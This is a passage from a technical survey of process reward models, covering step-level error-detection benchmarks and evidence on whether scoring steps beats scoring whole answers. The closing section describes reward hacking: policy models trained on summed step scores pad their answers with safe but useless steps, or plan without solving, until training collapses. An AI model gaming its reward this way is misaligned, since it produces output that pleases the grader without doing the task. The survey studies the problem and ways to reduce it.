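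Some PRMs output numbers with no natural cutoff between right and wrong. For these, the researchers chose the cutoff that gave the best F1 on the grade-school solutions and applied it to the rest. A PRM's low test score on harder problems can therefore come from a badly placed cutoff or from a failure to detect errors.

### PRMBench and its error types

*ProcessBench* doesn't show which kinds of error a PRM misses. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) takes correct solutions from PRM800K and uses GPT-4o to rewrite them with particular flaws, producing 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

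The nine types fall into three groups: simplicity (redundancy and circular logic), soundness (the next four rows of the table) and sensitivity (the last three). Each score is a weighted average of two F1 scores, one for recognising right steps and one for wrong steps. Labelling steps at random gives a score of 50.

| Type | What the PRM has to handle | People | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
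| Non-redundancy | A step that adds nothing | 80.2 | 50.4 |
| Non-circular logic | Reasoning that returns to an earlier step | 81.7 | 58.8 |
| Empirical soundness | A step that contradicts known facts | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| Step consistency | Two steps that contradict each other | 85.0 | 71.1 |
| Domain consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here | 81.3 | 72.2 |
| Confidence invariance | A false statement made with great confidence | 86.1 | 78.6 |
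| Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or premise | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| Deception resistance | A subtly altered statement that looks right | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Multi-solution consistency | Several correct solutions to one problem | 96.2 | 99.4 |

This PRM did no better than random labels on redundant steps. That failure is less serious because the PRM had learned to judge correctness, and a redundant step can be correct. Its near-perfect score in the last row is also less impressive because those solutions contain no errors, so a PRM does well by accepting every step. The low score for missing premises is more worrying for law and medicine, where arguments often fail because they leave something out.

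Overall, people scored 83.8 and the best models of early 2025 scored 68.8. Song and colleagues also found that many PRMs accept too many wrong steps. ReasonEval-7B, for example, recognised 95.5% of correct steps but only 21.2% of wrong ones.

They then compared seven PRMs on PRMBench and on best-of-8. The two rankings ordered about half of all pairs of PRMs the same way, as chance would produce. But all seven had best-of-8 averages between 72.7% and 75.1%, so small random differences could have changed the best-of-8 order. These results are good evidence that best-of-8 hardly separates these PRMs, and weaker evidence that finding errors and choosing answers are unrelated skills.

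PRMBench's solutions come from PRM800K, so PRMs trained on that dataset may be tested on solutions from their training data. Pisano and Navigli left such PRMs out of their PRMBench results.

### How best-of-N rewards tolerance

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Qwen PRMs for mathematics, made the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of test. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. In the best-of-8 test, each PRM chose the highest-scoring of eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks. A solution's score was the product of its step scores.

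| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd*'s data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

None of the four PRMs beat majority voting, which reached 66.2%. The PRMs in the last three rows rank in opposite order on the two tests. Of these, the PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and the worst at choosing answers, despite having the smallest training set.

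The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison, because the judge labels and the continuation labels cover the same solutions. The human labels cover different problems and solutions. The best-of-8 differences are small. Human labels score one point below the larger set of continuation labels, and about 0.7 of that point comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. The 16-point gap on *ProcessBench* is much stronger evidence of a difference.

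PRMs trained on continuation labels did worst on the hardest problems. On the grade-school part of *ProcessBench*, the one trained on the larger set had an F1 of 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, its F1 was 19.8, compared with 44.3 for human labels, and it located only 12.1% of the first errors and rejected almost half of the flawless solutions. This would be expected if the completer often failed on hard problems even after a correct step. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on pseudo-labels also had a very low F1 on *ProcessBench*, which again points to the value of real step labels.

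Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how often policy models reach right answers through flawed steps. In *ProcessBench*, annotators found an error in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers, 18.8% of those from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. A PRM is correct to reject such a solution, but doing so doesn't raise its best-of-N score and may lower it, as with chain A above, while a PRM that misses the flaw keeps the right answer.

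Many PRMs fail to detect a flawed step in a solution that reaches the right answer. *ProcessBench* contains 521 such solutions. Averaged over the four problem sets, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located the error in 3.8% of them, and the PRM trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. None of the other published PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested got above 28%.

They also found that four published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses. The final step usually contains the answer, and the lowest score largely determines both the minimum and the product of the step scores, so these PRMs were to a considerable extent grading the answer. Developers who choose versions by best-of-N performance may end up with a PRM that works like an ORM.

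#### Filtering the labels

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which the continuation labels and the judge agreed, about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on these did about as well on *ProcessBench* as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed.

With a larger dataset, hard and soft labels performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Noise had probably hidden the difference. Hard labels that required only one success in eight also beat every stricter threshold, though this may not hold for multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess can count as a success.

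Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered labels, averaged 67.6% on best-of-8 and reached an F1 of 73.5 on *ProcessBench*. It beat majority voting on all seven benchmarks and found 53.9% of the errors in solutions that reached the right answer. Error detection and answer selection can therefore improve together, but compared with the PRM trained on human labels, the best-of-8 average rose by less than three points while F1 rose by 17.

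### Step-level tests outside mathematics

The oldest broad test is *MR-Ben*, from 2024. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), it covers mathematics, logic, physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, which uses the much longer chains of thought that reasoning models produce. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers four sciences and five kinds of logic. REVEAL covers general-knowledge questions, but it is smaller and older than most of these tests, and its chains come from models that are now obsolete.

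| Test | Size | Who labelled the steps | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MR-Ben* | 5,975 questions in seven subjects | Human experts | 35.7 outside mathematics for a PRM |
| DeltaBench | 1,236 chains in mathematics, code, science and general reasoning | Graduates with Master's degrees or PhDs | 40.8 for GPT-4 Turbo |
| LSR-Ben | 3,595 chains in nine subjects | People with bachelor's degrees, in the relevant subject for science | 64.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 37.4 for a PRM |
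| MedPRMBench | 113,910 steps in 13,000 medical chains | Models inserted the errors and 86 physicians reviewed them | 75.4 for GPT-5.4, 86.6 for a PRM trained on similar data |

The numbers in the last column are not comparable because the tests measure different things. The original *MR-Ben* task is to find the first wrong step, explain the error and correct it, but the 35.7 comes from Pisano and Navigli, who scored only the location of the step.

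#### Long chains in DeltaBench

DeltaBench's chains average 4,418 tokens, which is too long to label line by line. GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, about 16 per chain, each with its own subtask. Annotators marked every section that contained an error, unlike the usual practice of marking only the first error. They also judged whether each section was useful and found 27% redundant.

He and colleagues turn a PRM's scores into verdicts by counting a section as wrong if its score is more than one standard deviation below the PRM's average. If the average is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.15, the cutoff is 0.65. This makes PRMs with different scales comparable, but it can also count sections as wrong when a cautious PRM scored them fairly high. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 29.2. These results all date from early 2025, and current models would probably do much better.

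#### Science and logic in LSR-Ben

LSR-Ben shows most clearly how far performance drops outside mathematics, because Sun and colleagues ran the same models on *ProcessBench*. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on *ProcessBench* to 37.4 on LSR-Ben, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 84.4 to 64.4. Part of the drop may come from LSR-Ben's longer reasoning chains, which average 13.7 steps. But the PRM lost about half its score while the general model lost less than a quarter, so the PRM has evidently learned something rather specific to mathematics.

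The labels also record the type of the first error. The four best PRMs missed 67% of errors that involved false outside knowledge, compared with 29% for the four best prompted models. The prompted models more often flagged a correct step before the first error than the PRMs did. GPT-5.5, run without extended reasoning, did so in 42% of flawed chains.

VersaPRM averaged 34.1, close to the best PRM, which is nine times its size. It was the best PRM in biology, at 44.3, and in three of the five kinds of logic, but it scored only 11.3 on deduction. The science questions come from MMLU-Pro, which also supplied VersaPRM's training questions, so some of them may have been in its training data.

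Three people labelled each chain. If they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could change their labels over two rounds. Depending on the subject, 72% to 92% of the final labels were unanimous, but this overstates how often people would agree independently. About 15% of the chains were excluded, for example because no majority formed or because the annotators had found no error in a chain with a wrong final answer.

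#### Medicine

MedPRMBench, by Zheng and colleagues, adapts PRMBench's scheme to 14 types of error, including missed safety checks and too narrow a list of possible diagnoses. Two physicians independently labelled the same steps and agreed on 84.7% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69.

Detection rates varied widely by error type, which the average score does not show. The trained PRM detected 97.5% of steps with altered numbers, but only 68.8% of those with a missed safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. Omissions are harder to detect than incorrect statements. Training on more examples of missed safety checks raised their detection rate by 20 points but also produced more false alarms.

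A high score also does not guarantee a general skill at finding errors. On MedPRMBench, a PRM built from Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.2, slightly higher than the 86.6 of one built from Qwen3 8B. On the mathematics benchmark ProcessBench, without further training, the Llama version scored 25.2 and the Qwen version 55.3. The best mathematics PRM, in turn, found only 31.7% of the wrong medical steps.

#### Law

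Legal benchmarks come close to providing this kind of test. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) has 59,771 step labels for 1,389 legal decisions, about 43 per decision. A model wrote most of them, and legal experts reviewed them item by item. The labels describe the reasoning in real decisions, so they serve as reference steps and don't mark a model's mistakes. To test a PRM, someone would need to compare a model's reasoning chain with these steps, and a good argument may use different steps from the court's.

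In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), five law students sorted the errors in 480 model outputs on Vietnamese legal texts into nine types, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.72 before discussion. However, their labels apply to whole outputs. *LexReward* (2026) examines legal reasoning chains more closely, using a model judge to look for steps in the wrong order, missing steps and inferences that the source does not support. Testing this scoring method would still require human labels.

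### Whole-answer preferences and model-written labels

When step labels are missing, researchers often test reward models on preferences between whole answers. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) does this for law, with tasks ranging from reciting statutes to drafting documents. RewardBench, the source of OpenPRM's main scores, does it for general requests.

Preferences between whole answers don't show whether a PRM scores individual steps correctly. Suppose one legal memo cites an invented precedent but is otherwise thorough, and another is accurate but misses the main issue. A lawyer might reasonably prefer the first. A PRM that agrees gets full credit, even if it scored the step with the invented precedent 0.99. A PRM that favours longer or better-organised answers could get the same credit. If each memo has ten steps, step labels would provide up to 20 judgements to check, while the preference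 provides one, which a random guess would get right half the time.

Labels written by another model show where a PRM and the labeller disagree, but not which of them is right. If the labelling model is right about 80% of steps, a PRM that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100%, while a perfect PRM scores 80%. The problem is worse when the labelling model also wrote the chains. On DeltaBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other reasoning models, so models seem to have trouble detecting their own errors.

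Human review doesn't remove this dependence entirely. MedPRMBench accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three models supported it, which excluded 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate cases. Some of the rejected corrections were presumably mistaken, but others may have identified errors that a doctor could detect and the models could not, which are the errors a medical PRM most needs to be tested on.

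## Whether scoring steps beats scoring the whole answer

Step labels help a reward model find errors in reasoning, but it is less clear that they help it choose correct answers. The most careful comparison outside mathematics favours scoring the whole response.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Uesato and colleagues compared process feedback with outcome feedback on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. One policy model learned to imitate human-written solutions, which counts as process feedback because every step is a target. Another wrote its own solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. The study measured the share of problems each model answered wrong (the final-answer error rate) and the share of its right answers that contained at least one wrong step (the trace error rate). Annotators estimated the trace error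 rate by checking 200 right answers per model.

| Policy model learned from | Choice among 96 samples | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

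Without a reward model, the two policy models reached the right answer about equally often, but the one that learned from final answers used flawed reasoning more often. One of its solutions states that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reaches the right answer. The annotators often disagreed, so the exact trace error rates are uncertain. But the model that learned from final answers had a higher rate whether errors counted only when both annotators reported them (7.9% against 4.8%) or when at least one did (31.7% against 18.0%).

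The last two rows compare an ORM and a PRM on samples from the same policy model. The PRM leads by less than one percentage point on both measures, which is too little to mean much. The PRM also started from the ORM's parameters, so the two models were not independent, and it had only 1,560 human-labelled solutions to learn from.

The ORM seems to have learned to check steps without being trained on step labels. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a language model than computing the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can more easily lead to good outcomes. An ORM trained on questions like the one about Mozart and Haydn would probably be less likely to learn to check dates.

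Training the policy model on the samples that the ORM scored highest, instead of on samples with correct answers, cut its trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. A model can also use reward scores to decide when not to answer. Skipping the 30% of problems with the lowest PRM scores cut the final-answer error from 14.1% to 2.7%, and using ORM scores gave a similar reduction.

### How many examples each kind of label needs

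Lightman and colleagues later found a clear advantage for step labels in mathematics, even when all the reward models were trained on the same solutions. One reason to expect this is that an outcome label shows only that a chain failed, so the learner has to work out which step was at fault. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that, for chains of $n$ steps, outcome labels require about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as step labels, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

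Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors" in the length of the chain, provided that the training data covers enough of the relevant situations. The two results are compatible, though they sound like opposites, because a factor of $n/\ln n$ is smaller than $n$ and so fits within a polynomial factor. Needing 20 times as much data is still a serious difference for a developer.

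Both results concern the number of examples, but the cost and accuracy of each label also matter. Checking the letter of a multiple-choice answer is almost free and always accurate, while labelling 20 steps of legal reasoning takes either an expert's time or a model judge that makes mistakes. Seven outcome labels could easily cost less than one set of step labels.

### A comparison across 14 subjects

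Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of reward model, each built from the same language models:

- The discriminative ORM reads the whole chain and outputs one number.
- The discriminative PRM outputs a number for each step, and the lowest one becomes the chain's score.
- The generative ORM writes an assessment and ends with "yes" or "no" on whether the answer is correct.
- The generative PRM writes a verdict for each step until it finds an error, then states whether the whole solution is correct.

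For the generative models, the score is the probability of "yes", averaged over several written assessments.

In mathematics, where the reward models were trained on PRM800K, the results mostly agreed with earlier work. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, which did worse than majority voting when built from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The generative models did better than the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM.

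For the other subjects, Lee and colleagues trained reward models on VersaPRM's chains from 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro. The table shows how often each one, built from a 14-billion-parameter model, chose the right answer from 16 responses.

| Policy model | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
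| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

The generative ORM did best with every policy model, while the two discriminative models scored almost the same. Lee and colleagues describe the generative PRM as "not competitive", which is fair in comparison with the generative ORM. But it came last with only three of the five policy models and second with the other two, and its average is within 0.1 points of the discriminative models' averages.

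They then tested the same reward models on other question sets without further training. The generative ORM was again the best on GPQA. For MedQA (medical exam questions) and LEXam (law exams), they used only chains from SmolLM3 and Gemma, because the other policy models did badly even compared with random guessing. Both generative models clearly beat the discriminative ones on these two sets. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on SmolLM3's chains and roughly matched it on Gemma's.

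The generative ORM was accurate but slow, taking 0.057 seconds to score a chain, over 100 times as long as either discriminative model. The generative PRM was faster, at 0.031 seconds, because it stops at the first error. Lee and colleagues recommend discriminative PRMs for short chains with clean labels when speed matters, and generative ORMs for most work across subjects.

The generative models also needed less data. When trained on a single subject instead of all 14, the discriminative models got much worse, while the generative ones got only slightly worse or improved.

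### Errors that add up with length

One explanation for the PRMs' weaker results is that a long chain gives them more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a PRM accepts each correct step with probability 0.95, its errors are independent, and a chain passes only if every step does. A fully correct chain of $T$ steps then passes with probability $0.95^T$:

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77, \qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

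Such a PRM would tend to choose short chains over equally good long ones. If it accepted 99% of correct steps, the 20-step chain would pass with probability 0.82, so small improvements in step accuracy matter a lot for long chains. Assuming that its mistakes are independent is pessimistic, because a PRM whose mistakes all fell on the same few chains could still accept nearly 95% of correct chains at any length.

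Lee and colleagues prove a more general version. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct given that the earlier steps are, and let $\hat u_t$ be the PRM's estimate. If the chain's score is the product of the estimates, the error in its logarithm is a sum over the steps:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\log \hat u_t - \log u_t)$$

Their theorem gives a lower bound on the average squared error of a discriminative PRM:

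$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the smallest possible average variance of the step errors, $k$ is the greatest distance between steps whose errors can be correlated, and $\rho$ limits how far such errors can cancel. The theorem assumes that $\sigma^2$ is larger than $2k\rho$, so the bound grows with the number of steps. With $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ and no correlation, a typical error multiplies or divides the score by at least 1.6 after 5 steps and 2.4 after 20. For a generative PRM, random variation between written assessments adds another term to the bound.

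The corresponding bound for ORMs doesn't depend on length, mostly because Lee and colleagues assume that the variance of an ORM's error has the same upper limit for every $T$. An ORM that reads 40 steps could well be less reliable than one that reads four, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. The proof for PRMs also requires multiplying the step scores, whereas the main experiments used the lowest one. In practice the two rules chose right answers about equally often.

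The measurements only partly support the explanation. As chains got longer, both PRMs became worse than the ORMs at recognising right answers. The pattern is weaker in answer selection. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between average chain length and the gain over majority voting was −0.608 for the generative PRM but only −0.058 for the discriminative PRM. It was 0.316 for the discriminative ORM and 0.399 for the generative ORM, but with 14 subjects neither is clearly different from zero.

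### Chains that recover from an error

A second explanation is that PRMs reject chains that make a mistake and then correct it. Lee and colleagues found that both PRMs did particularly badly on the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, which make up 15.3% of the benchmark. Larger ORMs did better than smaller ones, but larger PRMs did worse, perhaps because they had learned the first-error convention more thoroughly.

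The ORMs' scores depended on the reasoning as well as the answer. When the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other chains and left the last step unchanged, the scores dropped sharply. They dropped more for the larger ORMs, which seem to rely more on the reasoning.

Lee and colleagues call these solutions "aha" chains, after the moment when a model notices its own mistake, but their definition also includes solutions in which the model never notices the mistake and reaches the right answer by luck. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Qwen PRMs, gave PRMs credit for finding the errors in such solutions, whereas here a PRM loses credit for rejecting them.

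Better evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who collected correct mathematics solutions with and without self-corrected errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones. Skywork's PRM accepted 93% and 59%, and *Math-Shepherd*'s accepted 79% and 27%. So the problem is real, but its size depends heavily on the PRM.

Labelling the steps after an error can help. Yang and colleagues trained a PRM with such labels and had it choose from 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. It chose a right answer for 81.6% of the problems, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. PRO-Step also keeps the steps after an error, so that a search agent can get credit for a good query after a bad one.

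### Noisy labels and missing long chains

Errors in the step labels may also have hurt the PRMs. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM got much worse at recognising right answers, while the generative PRM held up well. Random flips only roughly imitate a model judge's errors, though, because a judge tends to repeat the same mistakes and a PRM can learn them.

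The paper attributes the generative PRM's poor results to consensus filtering. The filter kept an assessment for the generative ORM if its single verdict matched the outcome label. For the generative PRM, every verdict up to the first error had to match its label, which is less likely in a long chain. The filter kept 51% of the ORM's assessments and 28% of the PRM's, and it removed long chains disproportionately.

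Lee and colleagues measured the effect with the Wasserstein distance, which here is roughly the difference, in steps, between chain lengths in the training and test sets. It was 0.2 before filtering, 0.5 for the generative ORM's data and 3.1 for the generative PRM's. Engineering had the largest shift, at 12.7. Across subjects, the correlation between this distance and the generative PRM's gain over majority voting was −0.625 (95% interval about −0.87 to −0.14).

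This correlation doesn't show that the filter caused the poor results. The subjects with the largest shifts, such as engineering, chemistry and physics, involve a lot of calculation and may have longer or harder chains. A looser filter reduced the distance from 3.1 to 2.0 but raised the PRM's accuracy only from 64.3% to 64.8%, still far below the generative ORM's 70.0%. The remaining shift could explain most of that gap, but so could something else.

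### How far the result carries

Differences in labelling may explain the reversal between mathematics and the other subjects better than differences in subject. In mathematics, people had labelled the steps, and Lee and colleagues counted a solution as right only if every step was right. On MMLU-Pro, a language model had labelled the steps, and VersaPRM's developers estimate that about a quarter of its chains have a wrong label. The ORMs' training labels came from an exact check of the chosen letter, and the test used the same check. A fairer comparison would use human step labels in law or medicine, or add as many errors to the ORMs' labels as the step labels contain.

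One of the paper's experiments suggests that better labels would help somewhat. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the chains, which replaced about 60% of the step labels because of a parsing problem. The discriminative PRM's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, widening its lead over the discriminative ORM from 0.2 to 1.2 points, but it remained well behind the generative ORM.

The training method may also have favoured ORMs. Lee and colleagues used only supervised learning, and they trained small sets of added parameters, called adapters, instead of the full models. Changing the learning rate and adapter size made little difference to the PRMs, but reinforcement learning might matter more. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *StepWiser* that generative step judges soon stop improving under supervised training. They label a passage of reasoning by whether it raises or lowers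 the share of continuations that succeed, then reward the judge when its verdict matches the label. They report much better results than with supervised training, but these results are in mathematics, and reinforcement learning might improve ORMs too.

Reward models can still benefit from reading the reasoning. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that giving model judges the full chain of thought, rather than only the final answer, produced consistently better results in mathematics and programming. Lee and colleagues' ORMs also read the full chain, so their result favours judging the chain as a whole over judging each step separately.

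Best-of-N also leaves out the main advantage of scoring steps over scoring finished answers, which is the ability to guide a task while it is under way. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model judge chose among candidate actions at each step of an agent's task. Going from one candidate to nine raised the success rate by 7.0 points on TauBench (to 55.7%) and 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench (to 54.3%), two tests of agents that use tools.

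The largest gap in the evidence is for free-form answers. A legal memo has no multiple-choice letter to check, so an ORM would have to learn from preferences, rubric scores or a model judge, and its labels would be noisy too. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback otherwise. By that rule, step scores should be most useful for essays and memos, but step labels are also hardest to get for these tasks. OpenPRM's small gains from training on partial answers are encouraging, but its step scores came from ORMs.

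### Linking the steps to the outcome

Some newer methods train step scores and the final outcome together, so that a long chain doesn't accumulate separate errors. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, conditional reward modelling predicts $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is the first to put the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is

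$$S_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

If the three $h_t$ values are 0.02, 0.60 and 0.05, the chain's score is 0.98 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.37. For chains with right answers, training raises this product directly. For chains with wrong answers, it lowers the product and also teaches the model where the first error is. A correct 20-step chain can still score 0.95 if the model learns to keep each $h_t$ near 0.003. Ordinary PRM training provides no such incentive, because it treats each step separately.

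Choosing among 128 solutions per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the method picked a correct answer for 56.6% of 500 MATH problems. An ordinary PRM reached 54.6%, an ORM 49.2% and majority voting 44.8%. The method depended on step labels, since accuracy fell to 38.2%, well below the ORM, when the researchers removed the part of the training that locates the first error. The method also did well in five MMLU-Pro subjects, but that test did not include an ORM, so the results do not refute Lee and colleagues' finding.

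A product of this kind can only fall as the chain gets longer, so conditional reward modelling cannot represent recovery. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* adds it. After each step the chain is either valid or contains an unresolved error. The model predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, that step $t$ spoils a valid chain, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, that it fixes an invalid one. If $p_t$ is the probability that the chain is valid after step $t$, then

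$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t$$

with $p_0 = 1$. The table applies this to the earlier chain that corrects its own mistake about Haydn, with invented probabilities. Setting every repair probability to zero turns the formula into the product from conditional reward modelling, shown in the last column.

| Step | Break | Repair | Valid | Valid, without repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
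| 1. Mozart died in 1791. | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2. Haydn died in 1789. | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3. So Haydn died first. | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 4. Wait, Haydn died in 1809. | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 5. So the answer is Mozart. | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The last value is the score for the whole response, so the corrected chain gets 0.90 instead of 0.08. Step labels train the intermediate values, and outcome labels train the last one. An outcome label also adjusts the earlier predictions, because the last value depends on all of them.

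The researchers trained on a fifth of PRM800K and three times as many solutions with only outcome labels. They averaged best-of-N accuracy over six policy models and beam search accuracy over two sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Labels | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | Steps | 69.1% | 56.6% | 56.6 |
| Outcome-trained value model | Outcomes | 73.9% | 70.0% | 37.6 |
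| Conditional reward model | Both | 73.4% | 61.8% | 46.3 |
| State propagation | Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.8 |
| State propagation | Outcomes | 74.2% | 69.5% | 56.2 |
| State propagation | Steps | 72.0% | 59.7% | 58.3 |
| State propagation, no repair | Both | 73.6% | 68.9% | 64.5 |

Outcome labels alone were almost enough for choosing answers, while adding step labels raised the ProcessBench score by 9.6 points. The outcome-trained value model beat the ordinary PRM by 13 points in beam search, which relies on scores for unfinished chains. But the ordinary PRM was trained on relatively little data. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had far more step labels, reached 74.1% on best-of-N and 70.5 on ProcessBench.

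Repair added only 0.8 points to accuracy with best-of-N and 3.3 with beam search. In the trained model, each new value also depends little on the previous one. The median of $1-\alpha_t-\beta_t$, which measures this dependence, was 0.092, so a change of 0.5 in one value would typically change the next by less than 0.05. The model seems to score most partial chains afresh from their text, so the training signal from outcomes may matter more than the explicit record of errors.

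*The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes another way to handle recovery. The chain would become a graph in which each claim points to the claims it depends on. Anything the policy model has withdrawn would be removed, and the reward model would judge only the part still in use. For the Haydn chain, this would remove steps 2 and 3 and leave a sound argument. This method could suit legal or medical reasoning, where a writer may consider a rule or diagnosis and then reject it, but the reward model would first have to recognise what the writer has withdrawn.

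## What happens when step scores become a training reward

A policy model trained on a PRM's scores learns to write more of whatever the PRM overrates. Several methods reduce this problem, and the most successful ones also keep some reward for the final answer.

### Which step gets the credit

An outcome reward treats every step alike, so a mistake in the last of 20 steps makes all 20 less likely, including the 19 good ones. Deciding how much each step contributed to the result is the credit assignment problem.

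The standard approach in reinforcement learning credits each step with its own score plus the scores of the steps after it. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, describe this credit, called the return, in terms equivalent to

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the PRM's score for step $i$, $n$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$ (at most 1) reduces the weight of later steps. The training algorithm subtracts a baseline, such as the average for other chains on the same question, and makes steps with above-average returns more likely.

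Step scores can help most when every attempt at a question fails, because some failed attempts still contain good steps. P2S uses step scores only in this case. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics experiments, training with step scores matched the accuracy of training on final answers alone with about 30% as many updates.

### Ten safe steps beat three useful ones

Suppose the policy model answers "Who died first, Mozart or Haydn?" with ten true but useless sentences, such as "Both men were composers", and never names an answer. The PRM gives each sentence 0.90. Another chain states both death dates and draws the right conclusion. Its three steps score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, because the PRM is less sure about dates. With $\gamma = 1$, the returns from the first step are

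$$10 \times 0.90 = 9.00 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.90 = 2.65$$

The padded chain wins easily. A discount factor of 0.9 narrows the gap to 5.86 against 2.40 but does not close it.

Cheng and colleagues show the same effect in a real nine-step chain. The first three steps only planned the solution, and the PRM gave negative scores to four of the six steps that carried it out. Summing the scores gave the planning steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution steps had negative returns, including two that the PRM had scored highly. Training on these returns teaches the model to plan without solving the problem.

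When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Adding answer rewards for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

### Crediting only the worst step

Cheng and colleagues' remedy replaces the sum with the minimum, the rule that many researchers already use in best-of-N. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return is

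$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Extra steps can't raise this return. In practice, the method uses a smooth approximation that gives most of the weight to low scores. In the nine-step example, it made every step less likely and penalised the first wrong step most.

The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks. In the last column, about 800 of the 8,000 training problems also had an answer reward.

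| Policy model | Before training | Answer rewards only | Step rewards only | Step rewards and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

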